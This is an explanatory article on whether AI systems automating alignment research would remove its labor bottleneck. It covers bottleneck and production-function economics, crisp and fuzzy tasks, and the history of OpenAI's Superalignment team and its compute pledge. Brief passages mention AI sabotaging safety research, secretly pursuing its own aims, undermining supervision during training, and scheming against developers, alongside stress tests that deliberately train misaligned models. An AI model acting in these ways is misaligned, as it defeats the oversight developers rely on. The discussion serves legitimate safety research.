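# The claim that automated alignment researchers would remove the human labor bottleneck

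## The claim and what a research bottleneck is

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when they cannot supervise it closely. An automated alignment researcher is an AI system that does this work, from proposing ideas to running and interpreting experiments. Some people in the field expect such systems to remove the main obstacle to progress. They argue that alignment research moves slowly because few people have the skills for it and training more takes years. If an AI system could do the work about as well as those people, thousands of copies could run at once. Each further copy would need only more compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI models and to run experiments on them. The amount of alignment research would then depend on the supply of chips rather than the supply of researchers.

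OpenAI founded a research program on this idea in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set the goal of building "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and scaling it up with compute to align superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, within four years. Jan Leike, who led the program with Ilya Sutskever, explained what "human-level" meant to Daniel Filan in the podcast episode *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). He pictured AI taking over one type of task after another across the whole team, rather than filling the role of a single employee, while people moved to whatever tasks remained. The system would be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. He said that hiring more humans instead "doesn't scale that well".

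### Four parts of the claim

The claim bundles four statements together, and any of them could turn out false on its own:

1. Skilled labor is the scarce input to alignment research.
2. AI can supply that labor.
3. The added work turns into results that people can trust.
4. This happens soon enough to matter.

If AI can supply the labor but labor was never the scarce input, agents write a thousand experiments that then sit in a queue for chips. If the third statement is false, a laboratory ends up with a thousand papers and no good way to tell which are right. If only the fourth is false, the research is sound but arrives after the company has released the model it was meant for.

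The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), sorts the possible failures along similar lines, although he thinks the plan has a real chance. AI systems might not be capable of expert-level alignment research. They might be capable but still not deliver it, because the field is young and offers few worked examples to train on, nobody does the tedious engineering that each task requires, people cannot evaluate the output, or the AI sabotages the work. A laboratory with a good automated researcher might still give it too little time, compute, money, staff or attention from leadership.

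Carlsmith starts from roughly the first statement. He writes that humans are slow and scarce, and that if safety work stays limited by them while AI labor speeds up the development of more capable AI, they will probably run out of time. This is a good reason to want more alignment research per year, but it leaves open whether adding researchers is the way to get it. Research also needs other resources, and Carlsmith lists some that might run short even with a working automated researcher.

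### What makes an input a bottleneck

A bottleneck is the input that would raise research output most if each input were increased in turn by the same percentage while the others stayed fixed. If output Y depends on inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, the bottleneck is the input xᵢ with the largest value of (∂Y/∂xᵢ) · (xᵢ/Y), which is roughly the percentage gain in output from one percent more of that input. A scarce input is not necessarily the bottleneck, since a team with one statistician and no data may gain nothing from a second statistician.

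Suppose a team that runs safety experiments can code 4 experiments a week, run 10 on its computers, and have its senior staff check 12. It finishes 4 a week because coding is the bottleneck, and doubling its computers would change nothing. If AI agents increase the team's coding capacity tenfold, to 40 experiments a week, output rises only two and a half times, to 10, because the computers are now the bottleneck. Doubling the computers would then raise output to 12, the most the senior staff can check. More coding agents would not raise output further, either before or after the computers are doubled.

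Real research is less rigid than this, in ways that help the case for automation. Inputs can partly replace one another: agents with time to spare can plan experiments more carefully, so that each hour on the chips yields more. The steps also don't have to wait for each other. Carlsmith points out that people could let an automated research process run ahead, evaluate its work as it comes out, and step in only when they find a problem. The team in the example would then complete 20 experiments a week and check 12 of them. Whether its output is 20 or 12 depends on how much an unchecked result is worth. It may be worth nearly as much as a checked one for a minor engineering question, but probably not for judging whether a powerful model is safe to use.

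Seven inputs are plausible candidates for the bottleneck in alignment research. Four of them consist mostly of cognitive labor, the thinking work of research, whether people or AI systems do it:

- ideas, meaning new hypotheses and methods;
- execution, meaning the coding, running and analysis of experiments;
- evaluation, meaning the work of finding out whether a result is right and what follows from it;
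- choice of direction, meaning the decision about which problems deserve the effort.

Adding one kind of research labor doesn't necessarily add another. For example, an agent that can write code without tiring may be unable to judge which code is worth writing.

The other three are experiment compute, elapsed time, and authority within an organization, none of which researchers can get directly by thinking harder. Some alignment questions could need a great deal of compute. In Carlsmith's example, researchers discover that ordinary pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model, produces systems that secretly pursue their own aims, and they then have to try many different forms of pre-training. Such runs also take time, usually a few months each for the largest models, as Leike told Filan. According to *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence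 Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, has made the more general point that some necessary pieces of alignment research may be very hard to speed up in calendar time, even if others are not. Authority matters because a correct finding changes little unless somebody can act on it by assigning chips, changing how the company trains its next model, or delaying a release.

### The modest claim and the strong claim

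People who say that AI will accelerate alignment research can mean two different things. The modest claim is that AI speeds up some alignment work, which is true if even one task gets done faster. By 2026, even critics of the larger plan to automate alignment research accepted this claim. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute think the plan could go catastrophically wrong, but their paper *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) cites existing work in which AI agents improve scores on alignment metrics, generate test environments and monitor other models for bad behavior.

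The strong claim is that alignment progress will scale with AI capability, because each more capable generation of AI will produce the alignment research that the next one requires. Bowkis and colleagues describe this as a chain. A first agent, which must itself be trustworthy, helps to produce evidence that a second, slightly more capable agent is not scheming against its developers. The second does the same for a third, and so on up to superintelligence. Leike proposed a version of this idea in 2022 in *Alignment MVP* (short for "minimal viable product"). He argued that people may not be able to solve the whole problem, but they might build a system good enough to help find better solutions.

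The strong claim needs all four statements to hold, and to keep holding at every link of the chain, so evidence for the modest claim gives it only limited support. In the example team, the modest claim is true once faster coding raises output from 4 to 10, but the strong claim is false because output stops at 12 however good the coding agents become. A defender would reply that better AI will take over the checking too. That is a fair reply, but how much of the checking AI can take over depends on the kind of task.

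### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Leike distinguished between crisp and fuzzy tasks, and Bowkis and colleagues adopt his terms as the two ends of a spectrum. A task is crisp if someone can verify its success and experts reliably agree about it. Examples include coding an alignment experiment that a colleague has already specified and proving a theorem about a proposed training method. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success, and reasonable experts may disagree about it. One example is deciding how much researchers can learn about a large commercial model from an experiment on a small model they deliberately made deceptive. Another is deciding which lines of alignment research should get staff and chips next year.

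A fuzzy task can still have a correct answer. In a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike described problems in which the true answer "is out there somewhere" but people usually do not get to see it, so they have to build stand-ins for it. A fuzzy task can also be easy. People are good at judging whether a photograph shows a bus, though hardly anyone can write down exact rules for recognizing one. The trouble comes with the narrower set of fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong.

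Fuzzy tasks are especially common in alignment research. Researchers trying to make a model more capable can repeatedly change it, retrain it and score it on a benchmark, but alignment researchers want to know whether a model will do harm once it is in use, and they can't safely find out by releasing a powerful model and waiting. They therefore rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and the behavior of weaker models, and must judge what the results imply. Even tasks that look crisp require such judgments. For example, an agent that attacks a model to expose its faults must decide which faults to look for, how to set up the situation and how to interpret what the model did.

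Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research: work that aims to improve a number, ordinary empirical science, and conceptual work that people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. He worries most about the conceptual kind, and less about fuzziness itself. Even in empirical science, deciding whether an experiment was informative is a fuzzy question, but biologists and physicists answer such questions all the time, and further experiments tend to correct their mistakes. He expects much of alignment research to work the same way.

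The distinction matters for the bottleneck because crisp tasks have a reliable signal of success, and developers can train an AI system directly on that signal. This makes crisp tasks the natural ones to automate first and leaves people with the fuzzy ones. In the early stage of automation that Bowkis and colleagues sketch, humans still set the targets, choose the research directions and decide whether the evidence as a whole is good enough. Human judgment is labor too, so in one sense the labor bottleneck would remain, but the skill in short supply would be different from the one the agents had made more abundant.

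### The size of the field in 2023 and now

In 2023 it was plausible that alignment research was short of labor. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, put the number of people working full time on technical AI safety at about 300, with another 100 or so on policy and other non-technical work. The figures were rough, and readers corrected several in the comments, including the entry for the research group Epoch, which fell from 10 people to 4. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on OpenAI's program, cited the figure of 300 and guessed that the world had at least 100,000 machine-learning researchers, or roughly 300 for each person in technical AI safety. He estimated that about 7 of OpenAI's roughly 400 people were on its team for aligning superhuman systems.

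A September 2025 follow-up to the 2022 post counted about 600 technical and 500 non-technical workers. The technical figure had been growing by about 21 percent a year. At that rate the field doubles in a little under four years, nearly all the time OpenAI had given itself to solve the problem. The new count is also rough. It covers organizations that focus on safety, so it misses many academics and people who do safety work elsewhere. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley reported about 18 technical staff there, where the list had 10. The list also overcounts in places, since it includes Apart Research twice. The true number of technical workers is probably higher than 600, but still very small compared with the rest of machine learning.

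Both counts show that there were few alignment researchers, but not that one more would have helped more than extra chips or a better choice of problems, which is the marginal test. Aschenbrenner said that the numbers bothered him less than the research did. He saw very little work that tackled the central difficulties with a plan for solving them within five years. He wanted many more machine-learning researchers in the field, but part of his complaint was about what researchers were working on, and a thousand copies of the existing ones would presumably have kept working on the same things. Research fellowships now bring large numbers of junior people into technical safety work, and the shortage is now of senior researchers who can supervise them.

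## Why more AI labor was expected to speed up alignment

OpenAI made automated research part of its official plan in August 2022, almost a year before it announced the Superalignment program. Leike set out the plan with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu in *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), which had the same central idea as his *Alignment MVP*. Nobody knew of an alignment method that would keep working however capable AI became, so OpenAI would build a system to help look for one.

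OpenAI expected an automated alignment researcher to be easier to align than a general-purpose system, because it had to match people only in the fields that alignment research draws on. It would not need unrestricted internet access, and many of its tasks would be writing or coding. As it improved, it would take over almost all of the cognitive labor. Human researchers would spend more and more of their time reviewing its research, because OpenAI believed that reviewing research was substantially easier than producing it.

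### Tasks, chips and two buckets

Leike told Filan in July 2023 that he wanted AI to take over 99 or 99.9 percent of the team's tasks, because only then would the team produce many times as much research. He compared the plan to recruiting people into the field, except that "all you need to do is buy more GPUs", the chips that AI systems run on.

Leike sorted the tasks into two buckets. The first is the ordinary machine-learning work done at any AI company: coding experiments, running them and looking at the results. The second is everything else that alignment researchers do, much of which is deciding what to study. They have to choose experiments that would improve scalable oversight (methods that use AI to help people evaluate work they could not judge well alone) and decide what to do next after finishing a paper. Leike expected the wider field to automate the first bucket anyway, and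 his team's job was to automate the second. He thought this would have a very large effect because alignment was "still so vague and confusing" and experts disagreed about which directions were promising. That disagreement also makes many of the tasks in the second bucket fuzzy, and so harder to automate.

Leike wanted to give AI systems small, well-defined tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment after a given paper, so that they would not need long-run goals of their own. Filan pointed out that a large part of alignment research is working out what has to happen before anyone can build an aligned AI, which isn't a small task. Leike replied that researchers could write the broad goal into the instructions and chain many short tasks together. During training, people would judge whether a suggested direction looked better than any they could have thought of themselves, without waiting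 years to see how it turned out. He accepted that this would probably produce a less capable system than training on whole projects. That might lose a chatbot its customers, but an automated researcher doesn't have to compete in a market and only has to be useful and trustworthy. However, the system would learn to choose research directions from people who, as Leike had just said, disagree about them.

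### What would be left to solve

Filan also asked a harder question about an AI system that is good at alignment research: once people have aligned it, "do you even have any problems left for it to solve?" Such a system has to be smart, creative, able to plan, and very good at thinking about how AI systems go wrong. That combination may be dangerous in itself, so people have to align the system before they can rely on it.

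Leike told Filan that nobody could know in advance which skills would appear in which order. He thinks there are two alignment problems, one much easier than the other. The easier one is to align a roughly human-level system that works on a narrow range of research tasks, which he thought people might manage by extending methods they already had. The harder one is to align a superintelligence, which would be far smarter and faster, run at a much larger scale and be able to do any kind of task. People would also want much more confidence than a set of tests can provide. Leike hoped for formal verification or a learning algorithm with theoretical guarantees, but he said that neither he nor anyone else knew what a solution would look like.

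The first automated researcher would begin by aligning its own successor, rather than by working on the harder problem. This is the first step in the chain that Bowkis and colleagues describe. *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment research?* calls this process "alignment bootstrapping" and finds it in the plans of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and in independent plans by Sam Bowman of Anthropic, Joshua Clymer of Redwood Research and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research.

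Bootstrapping can start only if some AI system is capable enough to help with alignment but weak enough for existing methods to align it. OpenAI had listed the possible lack of such a system as a limitation of its plan, because the least capable models that could help might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned. AI agents now do useful work in the first bucket, so suitable systems evidently exist for that kind of work. This doesn't settle whether they exist for the second bucket, where Filan's challenge mostly applies.

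### The arithmetic of partial automation

Leike told Filan that automating nearly all the tasks would give "10x, 100x, 1,000x as much research output". These figures follow from Amdahl's law. If AI does a share *a* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, all the work gets done 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast. The speedup is 10x if AI does 90 percent of the work, 100x at 99 percent and 1,000x at 99.9 percent.

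The share of work automated has to be measured by time, not by the number of tasks. If a team automates 999 of its 1,000 tasks and the last one used to take a tenth of everybody's week, the gain is 10x rather than 1,000x. On a project that used to take 100 hours, automating 99 percent of the work leaves one hour for people, and automating 99.9 percent leaves six minutes.

Automated work also takes time. If a fraction *a* of the work is automated and goes *s* times as fast as before, the overall speed-up is 1/((1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*). With 99 percent of the work automated, the speed-up would be 100x if that work were instant, but only about 9x if it ran 10 times as fast as before, perhaps because it includes waiting for models to train.

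Checking is the task most likely to remain with people. Suppose that people spent 10 of a project's 100 hours checking the results, and that AI now does the other 90 hours instantly. The project still takes 10 hours, so the gain cannot exceed 10x, however many copies of the AI run and however capable they are. That cap rises to 20x if an AI assistant halves the checking time, and falls to 5x if the work takes twice as long to check because nobody on the team wrote it. Leike told Filan that once AI systems did the work of millions of people, nobody could look at all of it and give detailed feedback, which is why Leike's program included research on AI assistance for human judges. His larger figures depend on that research succeeding, because a person can't evaluate a 100-hour project in six minutes without a lot of help.

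### When extra labor runs into compute

The other thing that extra labor can run into is compute. Economists describe how two inputs combine with a formula called the constant-elasticity production function. For cognitive labor L and compute K, with equal weights on the two, output is

Y = (½·K^ρ + ½·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labor and compute can replace each other. If σ is very large, researchers can make up for missing compute by thinking harder. If σ is zero, the two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

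Suppose a team starts with L = 1 and K = 1, so its output is also 1. It then gets 100 times as much labor but no more compute.

- If the two inputs are perfect substitutes (ρ = 1), output is ½ + ½·100, or about 50.
- If σ is 1, the formula turns into what economists call the Cobb–Douglas function, which here is the square root of K times L. Output is 10.
- If σ is 0.5 (ρ = −1), output is 1/(½ + ½·1/100), or just under 2.

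The same increase in labor therefore multiplies research by 50, 10 or 2, depending on the elasticity, which is hard to observe. The table adds two elasticities between 0.5 and 1 because the dispute over AI research is largely about that range.

| Elasticity σ | Output with 10x labor | Output with 100x labor | Output with 1,000x labor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 5.5 | 50.5 | 500.5 | none |
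| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 3.2 | 10 | 31.6 | none |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10.4 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |

When σ is below 1, adding labor alone cannot raise output past a certain ceiling. At the start, neither input is the main bottleneck, since one percent more of either raises output by half a percent. After the hundredfold increase in labor, with σ = 0.5, compute is almost the entire bottleneck. One percent more labor then adds only about 0.01 percent to output, while one percent more compute adds 0.99 percent.

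The last row is Amdahl's law again, for a team that automates half its work. The weights matter as much as the elasticity. If compute has a weight of one tenth instead of one half, the ceiling at σ = 0.5 is 10 instead of 2.

### Estimates for AI research

Economists have tried to place AI research in this table, though they have studied research that makes AI more capable rather than alignment. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, companies shift more strongly toward compute if they can easily substitute it for labor, so they could estimate σ from the size of the shift. With 27 observations, one per company per year, they got an elasticity of 2.58, which means that labor can replace compute quite easily.

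Researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest current models, rather than compute as such. When Whitfill and Wu counted those experiments instead of compute, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. The theory rules out negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which is the left-and-right-shoes case. The two estimates differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, while models grew so fast that the cost of a single full-size experiment rose faster than wages.

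We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a later estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. The exact ratio would not matter if it had stayed the same, but if it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. Ho and Whitfill concede in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on weaker data than most people realize.

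Critics at the research group Epoch AI reasoned from American manufacturing, where the elasticity between labor and capital is about 0.7. If AI research were like that, even unlimited labor would speed it up less than sixfold. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replies that factory estimates come from cases where the ratio of labor to capital changed by about a factor of two, so applying them to a millionfold increase in labor is a very large extrapolation. The estimates also measure only the effect of more workers, whereas AI workers would become smarter and faster too. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that a company would progress six times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its best one rather than its typical one. Good researchers can also save compute by running smaller experiments and stopping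 bad ones early.

Forethought puts the elasticity for AI research most likely between 0.83 and 1, which means compute would hardly slow progress at first but might later. This estimate rests largely on the judgment that a ceiling below 10x is implausible, which is based on reasoning and conversations with AI researchers rather than measurement. One good piece of historical evidence supports the argument. Over the past ten years, models grew faster than the supply of chips, so the world could run fewer full-size experiments, yet algorithms kept improving. However, Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports research at the University of Chicago's XLab in which the improvements that helped most at large scale took the most compute to find and confirm. If that is generally true, researchers who rely on small experiments will miss the most important discoveries.

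In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues called the evidence on substitution inconclusive and asked a question that depends less on it, which is when AI progress would keep accelerating without growth in human labor or compute. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so one percent more effort has produced about one percent more efficiency. Multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. For progress to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must in turn multiply research effort by 2.7, or about 15 percent per point.

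Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9 percent, and they think even that is probably too high, because it relies on Anthropic engineers' own reports of a fourfold speed-up. AI labor was therefore not yet enough to sustain an acceleration alone, although Cunningham and colleagues believe that the return per point is rising. They also separate the compute used for experiments from the compute used to run AI workers, which the simple formula treats as one. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute running internal coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If a company doesn't buy more chips, each AI worker it adds leaves less compute for experiments.

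### What carries over to alignment

The elasticities do not apply to alignment. They describe how companies buy inputs for improving algorithms, where researchers can measure progress, and alignment has no comparable index.

The weight on compute is probably smaller in alignment, because theoretical work needs almost none and much empirical safety research uses small models. Extra labor therefore produces more progress before compute limits it. But in 2024, Anthropic researchers who were cataloguing the internal features of one of the company's models thought that finding all of them would take much more compute than training the model had. And if the most important alignment failures appear only in the largest models, something like Josephson's result would apply to alignment too.

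Outsiders also have a harder time telling whether a safety team is short of compute. When a company buys its inputs as cheaply as it can, each input's share of spending equals the percentage gain in output from one percent more of it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models, which suggests that compute counts for more than labor in AI development generally. But executives decide how many chips a safety team gets, and that may be far fewer than the team would choose to pay for.

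One result applies to alignment research almost unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues consider an algorithm whose total resource use is the sum of two parts, where AI helps to improve only one of them. Progress speeds up for a while, then stalls once the other part accounts for most of the total. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to verify. Alignment research has a similar split between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Automating the crisp tasks could produce a burst of results, followed by a slowdown when the fuzzy ones take up nearly all the remaining time.

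The economists' models also leave out the need to check whether a new method works. They count a better algorithm as progress as soon as somebody finds it. A company usually learns soon enough whether its new model beats the old one, but a better alignment method helps only if people have good reason to believe it works.

### Whether alignment researchers stack

This arithmetic assumes that units of labor add up, which Soares doubts. He has written that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack", meaning that a team with four times as many highly skilled people doesn't finish in anything like a quarter of the time. In his view, anyone with the vision to lead research sets off in a new direction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two of the field's early leaders, gained nothing from each other's research programs, as he sees it, and adding John Wentworth, who has a third program, sped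 up neither of them. Good support staff and like-minded colleagues might make one of these people twice as fast. Soares had tried several ways of getting leading researchers to work in the same direction, and all failed.

He imagines that every such program would eventually succeed, but only after 30 years of study. Starting a thousand new programs would then produce a solution no sooner than 30 years after the first one began. He admits that this is crude, since real programs differ in length and a new one might turn out to be short.

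Soares's evidence is one insider's view of a small group, mostly theorists, who each had their own idea of what the problem was. Empirical teams at AI companies routinely divide up work, so their members' efforts probably add up better. But his point applies well to Leike's second bucket, the work of finding the right direction.

The natural reply to Soares is that AI systems would be faster as well as more numerous, and only the added speed answers his objection. Leike told Filan that automated researchers might do "thousands of years of equivalent work within every week". At the low end, 1,000 years of work a week is 52,000 years of work a year. A company could get this from 52,000 AI researchers who think at human speed, but Soares's 30-year path would still take 30 years. It could get the same amount of labor from 1,000 AI researchers who think 52 times as fast as a person, and one of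 them could finish the path in about seven months.

But experiments also take time. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that an experiment contains computations that must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments to run at once, but only faster chips or other new technology can shorten each one. So the reply to Soares works best for theory, in which a researcher mostly has to think, and less well for work that requires a long series of training runs. Unfortunately, alignment theory is also the kind of work that people find hardest to check.

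Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI and one of Cunningham's co-authors, adds a problem that Soares's human researchers don't have. Copies of one AI model are easy to coordinate because they start with the same knowledge and can share their code and logs without training, but they also share the same biases. A hundred Einsteins, he suggests, might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Soares's visionaries pursue different research directions, while a thousand copies of one model might all pursue the same one, which could be wrong. Trammell thinks developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, but he considers the present lack of variety a severe limitation. He proposes to measure the problem by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research task for a fixed time and seeing when the extra agents start to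 duplicate each other's work.

### The race with capabilities research

Carlsmith fears that people doing the safety work alone would run out of time, in which case even a modest speed-up might be essential. He compares the capability of the most powerful AI a developer has built with the highest capability the developer knows how to make safe. The first must stay below the second all the way up to superintelligence. AI labor can raise either level. If it raises only the first, developers must hold back their most powerful systems or hope the problem turns out to be easy.

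Alignment research could quickly fall behind if AI sped up only capabilities research. Suppose a company is five years away from a dangerous level of capability at the present pace, and people would also need five years to do the alignment work for that level. If AI makes capabilities research 10 times as fast and people still do the alignment work alone, the company reaches the dangerous level in six months with a tenth of that work done. If AI also makes alignment research 10 times as fast, the work is finished just in time. If human checking limits that speedup to 5 times, half the work is done by then.

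Carlsmith also has an argument for automation that doesn't depend on a race. If people could solve the whole alignment problem alone, AI researchers as good as the best human experts could solve it too, and sooner. Building such AI researchers is probably easier than solving the whole problem. If no amount of expert-level work would be enough, human and automated research would both fail, although automated research might still produce evidence that persuades people to stop. This is a strong reason to try to automate alignment research, but it doesn't show that the attempt will work or that alignment will speed up as much as capabilities research.

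Leike gave Filan a reason to think that automation would speed up alignment more than capabilities research. Far more people work on making AI more capable than on aligning it, so if both communities benefit equally from automation, the smaller one gains more. Rough figures are 300 technical safety researchers and 100,000 machine-learning researchers. If each group gets the equivalent of 10,000 extra workers, the safety group grows to about 34 times its size, while the other grows by 10%. But if every researcher in both groups gets 10 AI assistants, both groups grow elevenfold and the ratio between them doesn't change. Leike's conclusion follows only if the two groups get similar amounts of AI labor in total, and a company has no particular reason to divide it that way.

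The production function gives a better argument for the same conclusion. Suppose that σ is 0.5 for both kinds of research, and that compute has a weight of one half in capabilities research but only one tenth in alignment research. A hundred times as much labor then doubles the output of capabilities research and multiplies the output of alignment research by about nine. These weights are invented, but if capabilities research does depend more on compute, the same increase in labor raises the output of alignment research more.

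*Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* quotes a passage from Leike's 2022 essay in which he admitted that a system close in design to his automated researcher might speed up AI progress more than alignment. Most of the time in empirical alignment research goes into tasks that resemble ordinary machine-learning work, so by the time AI could contribute much to alignment, it might already be automating the rest of AI research. Capabilities researchers would benefit from the automation of these tasks at least as early as alignment researchers did, and the tasks specific to alignment would still need to be automated. How much alignment gained in the meantime would depend on how a company divided its chips and AI labor between alignment and capabilities. In 2023, OpenAI committed 20 percent of the compute it had secured so far to aligning superintelligence.

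## What happened to OpenAI's plan and its compute pledge

OpenAI's team for this plan lasted about ten months of the intended four years. OpenAI announced it on July 5, 2023, and disbanded it in May 2024, after both of its leaders had left. People familiar with the team's work said that it never got the compute OpenAI had promised. The case suggests that compute was the scarce input, because OpenAI had already decided to automate alignment research and had hired people to do it.

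### The commitments of July 2023

Before it could scale anything up, the team had to align a first automated alignment researcher. OpenAI divided that job into three streams of work:

- a training method that scales, which combines scalable oversight with research on how models carry human supervision over to tasks nobody can supervise;
- validation of the resulting model, with automated searches for bad behavior and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings;
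- stress tests of the whole process, in which researchers deliberately train misaligned models and confirm that their methods detect the worst kinds of misalignment.

OpenAI therefore planned to automate some of the checking as well as the research. AI would help with the checking in the first two streams, and the third would test whether it worked. A stress test is a fairly well-defined task, because researchers know which models they corrupted and can count how many their methods detect. How closely planted faults resemble accidental ones is much harder to define.

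OpenAI aimed to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". The deadline is July 2027, which has not yet passed. OpenAI called the goal incredibly ambitious and did not guarantee success. It explained in a footnote that it had chosen superintelligence over artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as a person) because nobody knew how fast the technology would develop and it preferred to prepare for the harder case. It warned in another footnote that existing methods might fail for further reasons, such as models learning to detect and undermine supervision during training.

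In a third footnote, OpenAI said that solving the problem includes giving evidence and arguments that convince the machine-learning and safety community that it is solved. By this standard, a method that worked would not count if nobody had good reason to believe in it. If OpenAI could not become highly confident in its solutions, it hoped its findings would at least help others plan.

One weakness of the standard is that a community can be convinced too early or never agree at all. Researchers in 2026 were far from agreement. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough, and David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, who cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent. But Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote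 in September 2026 that his company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Singh's *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* quotes Hubinger along with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who believed ten months before the deadline that no laboratory had sufficiently solved alignment and monitoring.

### What 20 percent could mean

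AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported that Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount". The actual amount depends on how one reads the pledge. OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The words "to date" seem to fix the amount at 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. But the South China Morning Post described the pledge as 20 percent of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could easily mean a share of a growing supply.

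In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an investigation for Fortune, Kahn (2024) cites a source who said that OpenAI never set clear metrics for calculating the 20 percent. Nobody told the team whether it would get 20 percent each year for four years, 5 percent a year, or perhaps 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could supply 100 units of compute a year, and its fleet then doubled every year. Over four years the fleet would supply 100, 200, 400 and 800 units, or 1,500 in total. The table shows how many units would go to alignment under each reading, with the share of that year's fleet in brackets.

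| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total units | Share of all four years' compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 amount each year | 20 (20%) | 20 (10%) | 20 (5%) | 20 (2.5%) | 80 | 5.3% |
| 5% of the 2023 amount each year | 5 (5%) | 5 (2.5%) | 5 (1.3%) | 5 (0.6%) | 20 | 1.3% |
| 1% for three years, then 17% | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.5%) | 1 (0.3%) | 17 (2.1%) | 20 | 1.3% |
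| 20% of the growing fleet | 20 (20%) | 40 (20%) | 80 (20%) | 160 (20%) | 300 | 20% |

The most generous reading provides 15 times as much compute as the least generous ones. Even 20 units every year, which sounds like a fifth of the company's resources, would be one fortieth of the fleet by the fourth year, or less than one percent if the fleet tripled each year instead of doubling. OpenAI's real plans grew sharply. By October 2025, it had committed about $1.4 trillion to roughly 30 gigawatts of computing capacity, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*.

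If an alignment team has to study models close to the largest in use, and those models keep growing, the same 20 units of compute also allow fewer full-size experiments each year. Under the schedule that leaves most of the compute to the fourth year, the team would have very little while it was still working out its methods, and a large supply only when it had almost no time left to act on what it learned.

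OpenAI also did not make clear which teams would get the compute. It dedicated the compute to "solving the problem", called the new team its "chief basic research bet", and said it expected many other teams to contribute. So it could arguably have counted other teams' work toward the pledge.

Altman loosened the pledge further in August 2024, after the team was disbanded. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that he reaffirmed a commitment of at least 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources to safety measures. That may be a larger amount, because it is no longer tied to what the company had in 2023, but its purpose is much broader. The original announcement had described the team's work as additional to OpenAI's efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer. Under the new wording, testing the next version of ChatGPT would presumably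 count, so OpenAI could meet the commitment without doing any research on superintelligence.

### The end of the team

Sutskever announced his departure in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned within days. Reports differ on the exact day, but Kahn dates Leike's announcement to Friday, May 17, two days after Sutskever's departure. Fortune (2024) reported that Leike wrote he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities for quite some time, "until we reached a breaking point". OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company.

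Leike also said publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that its research was getting harder and harder. Half a dozen people familiar with the team gave Kahn a more detailed account. OpenAI allocated compute in a budget it revised every quarter, and the team's share never came close to 20 percent of what the company had secured by July 2023. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for extra capacity, known inside the company as "flex" compute, but senior executives routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions.

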